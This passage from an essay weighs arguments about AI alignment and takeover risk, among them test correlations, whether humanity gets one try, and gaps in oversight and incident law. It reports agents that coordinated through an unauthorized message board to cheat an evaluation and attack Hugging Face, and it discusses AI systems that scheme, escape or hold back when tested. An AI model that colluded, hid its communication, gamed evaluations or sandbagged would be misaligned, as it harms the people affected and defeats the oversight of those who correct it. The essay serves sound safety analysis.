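Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between different alignment tests was only about 0.11. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests of ability in different categories. If these figures are comparable, good behavior on one test is a much weaker predictor of good behavior on another than ability in one category is of ability in another. This is roughly what Soares and Yudkowsky would predict. However, the two studies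 covered different models, and Epoch AI's figure is inflated because newer models beat older ones at nearly every test of ability. OpenAI's recent models also remained relatively weak on corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, which is the most important trait if a model's other alignment traits fail.

Behavior outside such experiments has been less reassuring. OpenAI agents coordinated the July attack on Hugging Face over several days through an unauthorized message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR. In a summary of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board, all of which were supposed to be working separately.

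This incident shows that trained limits can fail in many copies of a model at once, and it counts against Carlsmith's hope that if a few copies misbehave, the rest will help to stop them. It wasn't a small version of Soares's scenario, because the agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation and showed no sign of wanting to run the world.

None of this evidence comes from a system that could have overpowered humanity, and Soares said in advance that good behavior from weaker systems wouldn't reassure him. Still, the results are evidence against the view that trained behavior collapses as soon as a model faces situations unlike its training. The behavior often holds, but not reliably enough for a system whose first serious failure could be impossible to correct.

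### One try or many?

Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test." *More Was Possible*, Collier's September 2025 review of their book, argues that this depends on a sudden jump in ability. If AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, people will have more than one shot because they can learn from each generation. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but it has spent years there. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, sent jealous, angry messages to a journalist. Such hostility later became very rare in ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users when Collier wrote.

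Max Harms, who works on alignment, replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* with the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. People's existing knowledge of spacecraft would help, but if they detected the asteroid late, they would still have only one chance to deflect it. The number of tries depends on how much harm a failure would do. Developers can learn from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but they still won't have worked with one that could succeed. A weak AI may also have no use for scheming, so the first AI able to take over might be the first to put much effort into it. Harms agrees that slower progress would be safer, but he denies that continuous progress has to be slow, since the AIs in *AI 2027* improve continuously and still kill everyone.

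Christiano argued in 2022 that people can learn from experiments and failures before the first critical try at alignment, though he agrees with Yudkowsky that they must get that try right. He says researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study in advance how an AI might deceive its trainers. Developers can also keep training a system as its abilities grow, so they don't have to trust a very intelligent system that was trained only when it was much less intelligent. His main worry is that a company can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to do the work in time. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions to handle, but not much harder as a scientific problem.

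Suppose a line of AI systems has A flaws that show up in weak systems and H flaws that appear only when a system could actually win. If developers fix a share d of the visible flaws in each generation, then

flaws left after n generations = A × (1 − d)ⁿ + H

If there are 90 visible flaws and 10 hidden ones, and researchers fix half the remaining visible flaws in each generation, about 11 flaws are left after six generations, 10 of them hidden. Collier is right that the number of visible flaws shrinks quickly, given enough generations and enough time to study each, but Harms is right that the number of hidden flaws doesn't. The experiments Christiano recommends could make hidden flaws visible early, for instance by giving a weak system a convincing but false opportunity to escape. Nobody knows how many hidden flaws there are, or how many of them such experiments could reveal.

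### Would anyone notice in time?

Many AI developers have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. They usually test a model before release to see whether it has reached one. Most tests measure only what the model can do when tested, though Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research also counts expected progress.

That is a reasonable approach while a model's weights stay fixed. If a system goes on learning in use, the result expires:

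time until the result is out of date = distance below the threshold / ability gained per month

A system that is 20 points below a threshold and gains 2 points a month will cross it in ten months. If it gains 20 points a month, it will cross in one, perhaps before anyone has scheduled another test. Copies that learn from different customers would also become different systems, so we might learn little about the rest by testing one. These are mostly future problems, because companies still freeze their models' weights and today's systems learn rather poorly from their own notes. But the autonomous learner that worries Byrnes would keep learning after its release. He doubts that any testing before release could give us high confidence in it, just as we can't predict what humanity will want in the distant future from everything we know about people so far.

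*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. Audits are less informative for a system that keeps learning, so more depends on monitoring. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that monitoring is also getting harder, partly because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

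State laws also require large developers to report safety incidents to the government. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to provide similar frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

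The difference between the two deadlines could matter in an attack like the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI dated to July 7–13. If a developer noticed a similar attack on its first day and both laws covered it, the developer would have to tell New York by the fourth day, while the attack was still going on, but could wait until more than a week after it ended to tell California. Either report would help other developers only if officials passed on the warning.

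Both deadlines are for reporting incidents, and a gradual gain in ability isn't one. A developer would have nothing to report if its system became dangerous several months after its last test but behaved well in the meantime. Lawmakers could reduce this gap by requiring a new test whenever a system had learned more than a set amount. This test would probably catch a system that had simply become more capable, but it might miss one that recognized the test and held back.
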